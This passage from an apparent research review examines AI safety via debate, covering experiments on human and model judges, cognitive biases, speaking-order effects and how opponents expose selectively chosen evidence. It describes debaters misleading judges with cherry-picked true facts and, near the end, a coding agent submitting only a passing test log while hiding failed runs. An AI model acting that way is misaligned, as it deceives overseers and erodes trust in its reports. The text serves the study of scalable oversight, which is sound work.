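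An opponent without the story could only ask whether the colonel was still wearing his coat, and the accuser might answer with another true quotation that avoided the question. Judges in consultancy were in much the same position. Khan and colleagues analysed 161 wrong verdicts by people. Judges were wrong in 22% of consultancies. In 74% of those cases, they had failed to get the key evidence out of a consultant who was defending the wrong answer. When their questions produced no contrary evidence, they couldn't tell whether none existed or the consultant was hiding it, a doubt that also defeats Milgrom's argument from silence.

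Human judges were wrong in 12% of debates. In 67% of those cases (about 8% of all debates), the debater with the correct answer had chosen its quotations poorly, often missing a passage that would have proved its answer or disproved its opponent's claim. Inattentive judging contributed to 25% of the errors (about 3% of all debates). Debaters could use the text to correct a false claim, but only if they found the right passage.

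A challenge corrects a misleading claim only if the opponent finds the missing passage and the judge then gives it enough weight. If the opponent finds it 90% of the time and the judge gives it enough weight in 60% of those cases, the challenge corrects only 54% of misleading claims. The opponent's search seems to have been the weaker step in Khan and colleagues' debates, and a more recent experiment tested the judge.

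### Debates from a fixed pool of facts

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) generated 68 debates about four detective stories, including *The Diamond Necklace*. One side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both sides worked from the same story and were told not to invent facts.

Each side gave three speeches. In the first, it told the story using true facts that favoured its position. In the second, it argued that its suspect was guilty, and in the third, it rebutted the other side. In the rebuttal, it could reinterpret evidence from earlier speeches but not add any. The final analysis included 369 people recruited online. Each read one debate without seeing the story and chose the side they thought was accusing the culprit.

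Four of the debates, one for each story, were unaltered. In the other 64, the researchers altered one side's argument and rebuttal in one of four ways. They did this for the side accusing the culprit as often as for the side accusing the innocent suspect. The last column shows how far verdicts shifted towards the altered side, in percentage points.

| Alteration | What changed | Shift (95% confidence interval) |
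| --- | --- | --- |
| Verbosity | The side gave an additional reason with its own facts | 11.1 (−0.8 to 22.3) |
| Anchoring | The side kept returning to one fact from its opening | 9.2 (−2.4 to 20.4) |
| Jargon | The side described ordinary facts in legal or technical terms | 7.2 (−3.9 to 17.8) |
| Fallacies | The side used flawed reasoning, such as a false choice between two options | 7.1 (−3.9 to 18.0) |
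| **All four** | | **8.6 (2.9 to 14.2)** |

The alterations clearly worked as a group, but the evidence for any single one is inconclusive. The average effect is probably larger than ordinary rhetoric would have, because the researchers kept an altered debate only if it moved at least one of six model judges in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction.

The 8.6 points mainly measure the effect of presentation. Both sides chose favourable facts in every debate, including the plain ones, so the experiment has no comparison that isolates the effect of selection. Verbosity comes closest to providing one because it added facts, but a judge may be right to give some weight to an additional true reason.

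The opponent also had no chance to respond, because Liu and colleagues altered one side's speeches and left the other side's unchanged. So the opponent never pointed out a fallacy or put the jargon into plain language. The results show that judges are vulnerable to these techniques, but not whether they would still be vulnerable after a direct reply.

The judges' poor accuracy on unaltered debates is more worrying for debate as a method. They chose the debater who accused the culprit in only 37 of 72 verdicts, about what guessing would achieve. Their accuracy on the altered debates was almost the same, as expected given that the alterations helped each side equally often.

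### Speaking first

Judges also seemed to favour whoever spoke first. They were correct 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when the other debater did. In the plain debates, the figures were 75% and 32%.

Liu and colleagues treat this as purely an effect of speaking order, but their design can't establish that. The culprit's accuser always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two, so the difference could come from the stories themselves. Votes from a website where readers solve the full mysteries give some support to the order explanation. Those readers found it hardest to tell the culprit from the innocent suspect in *The Diamond Necklace*, yet the debate judges did better on that story than on either story in which the culprit's accuser spoke second. Running each debate in both orders would settle the question.

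Khan and colleagues avoided this problem by having both debaters write each round at the same time. They also showed model judges every debate twice with the positions swapped, because some models changed their verdict when only the order changed.

### When the judge has the missing fact

The necklace debates probably included the sentence about the colonel's coat, because the researchers' plan called for Fiona's accuser to give the main facts in the colonel's favour, including the coat in the closet, in both its opening and its rebuttal. Even so, many judges who explained their verdict by who had the opportunity pointed to the colonel's large pockets. Only 2 of the 13 judges who relied mainly on opportunity chose the right side.

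Judges who relied on physical evidence in that story were right 29 times out of 34. Liu and colleagues suggest that directing judges towards such evidence might help. But the main physical clue was Fiona's heel marks, so judges who cited it had usually already decided she was guilty. In the story about a missing quarterback, judges who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the others.

Recognising manipulation may partly protect people from it. Of the 297 people who judged altered debates, 88 correctly identified the altered side. Of those 88, 48% had voted for that side, compared with 63% of the others. However, the researchers asked about bias only after the verdict, and people may be quicker to see bias in a side they have just rejected. Those who identified the altered side were also no better than the others at finding the culprit.

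Model judges can make a similar mistake even when they have all the evidence. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, tested models on 150 factual claims that a dataset labels as having conflicting evidence. The models could answer "conflicting" and had instructions not to pick a side in such cases. A panel of three models still picked a side for 18.7% of the claims, and four newer models judging alone did so for 21.3% to 48.0%. For example, the evidence on whether face masks cause a lack of oxygen included a general denial and an exception for people with lung disease who wear N95 masks for long periods. The panel saw both and judged the claim refuted with 96% confidence.

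When Xu asked again in a new conversation whether the evidence pointed both ways, two of the models recognised the conflict in about two thirds of the cases where they had first ignored it. A checker could therefore ask this as a separate question before it gives a verdict. These rates depend on the dataset's labels, which nobody has independently confirmed for this category.

### Conditions that favour each side

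Human judges were right in 88% of Khan and colleagues' debates and about half of Liu and colleagues'. The experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to one cause, but most of the differences favoured the correct side in the earlier one:

| | Khan and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions | Everyone who read the story without a time limit had answered correctly | Mysteries that require inference |
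| Evidence | Exact quotations that the debaters chose | Facts that the researchers' system assigned to each speech |
| Replies | Could answer the opponent's words and add quotations | Followed a fixed plan and could not add evidence |
| Judges | 21 people, selected after training and a test | 369 people, after one practice debate |

The type of question may matter most. If one short passage settles the question, an opponent only has to find and quote it, but when the answer depends on several clues, both sides can quote accurately and the judge still has to do the reasoning. Khan and colleagues chose clear questions, yet 26% of the wrong verdicts in their debates involved an answer that was hard to demonstrate with quotations.

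Later research supports the importance of a hidden text. Qian's *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) reports that a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues found that debate helped when the debaters could see an article hidden from the judge. In that study, results on other tasks were mixed, and extra turns did not help significantly. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also attributes debate's advantage over consultancy in hidden-text experiments to the evidence debaters reveal, and notes smaller gains in mathematics, coding and logic.

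Debate can help human judges even when there is no hidden text. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about little-known scientific and technological developments. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% afterwards, while a single consultant did not improve it. Results for model judges varied: GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. These debates had no quotation check, so the human judges' improvement suggests that an opponent helps even when the judge can't verify the evidence. But 57.6% accuracy is far too low to rely on when deciding whether to act on a claim.

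In mathematics, a rule about evidence can partly replace a quotation check. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes a judge instructed to reject any solution that relies on an advanced result without proving it, because the debater might cite a result that doesn't exist.

Opponents are useful mainly for informing the judge, since agents seldom withdraw a claim when challenged. When Qian had groups of models debate opinion questions, they ended with their initial answer more than 90% of the time. Two agents trying to settle a dispute without a judge may keep disagreeing.

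When agents pass claims to each other, the opponent could be a second agent that has the same documents and is allowed to add evidence. The paired agents that Singha Roy and colleagues used to detect smoothing already work in much this way. The opponent needs access to everything the sender could have selected from, which may be more than the documents the sender cites. If a coding agent submits only the log of a passing test run, for example, the opponent also needs the logs of any failed runs. Even genuine records can go out of date, and the opponent can't correct an outdated one unless it can also check the current state of the code.
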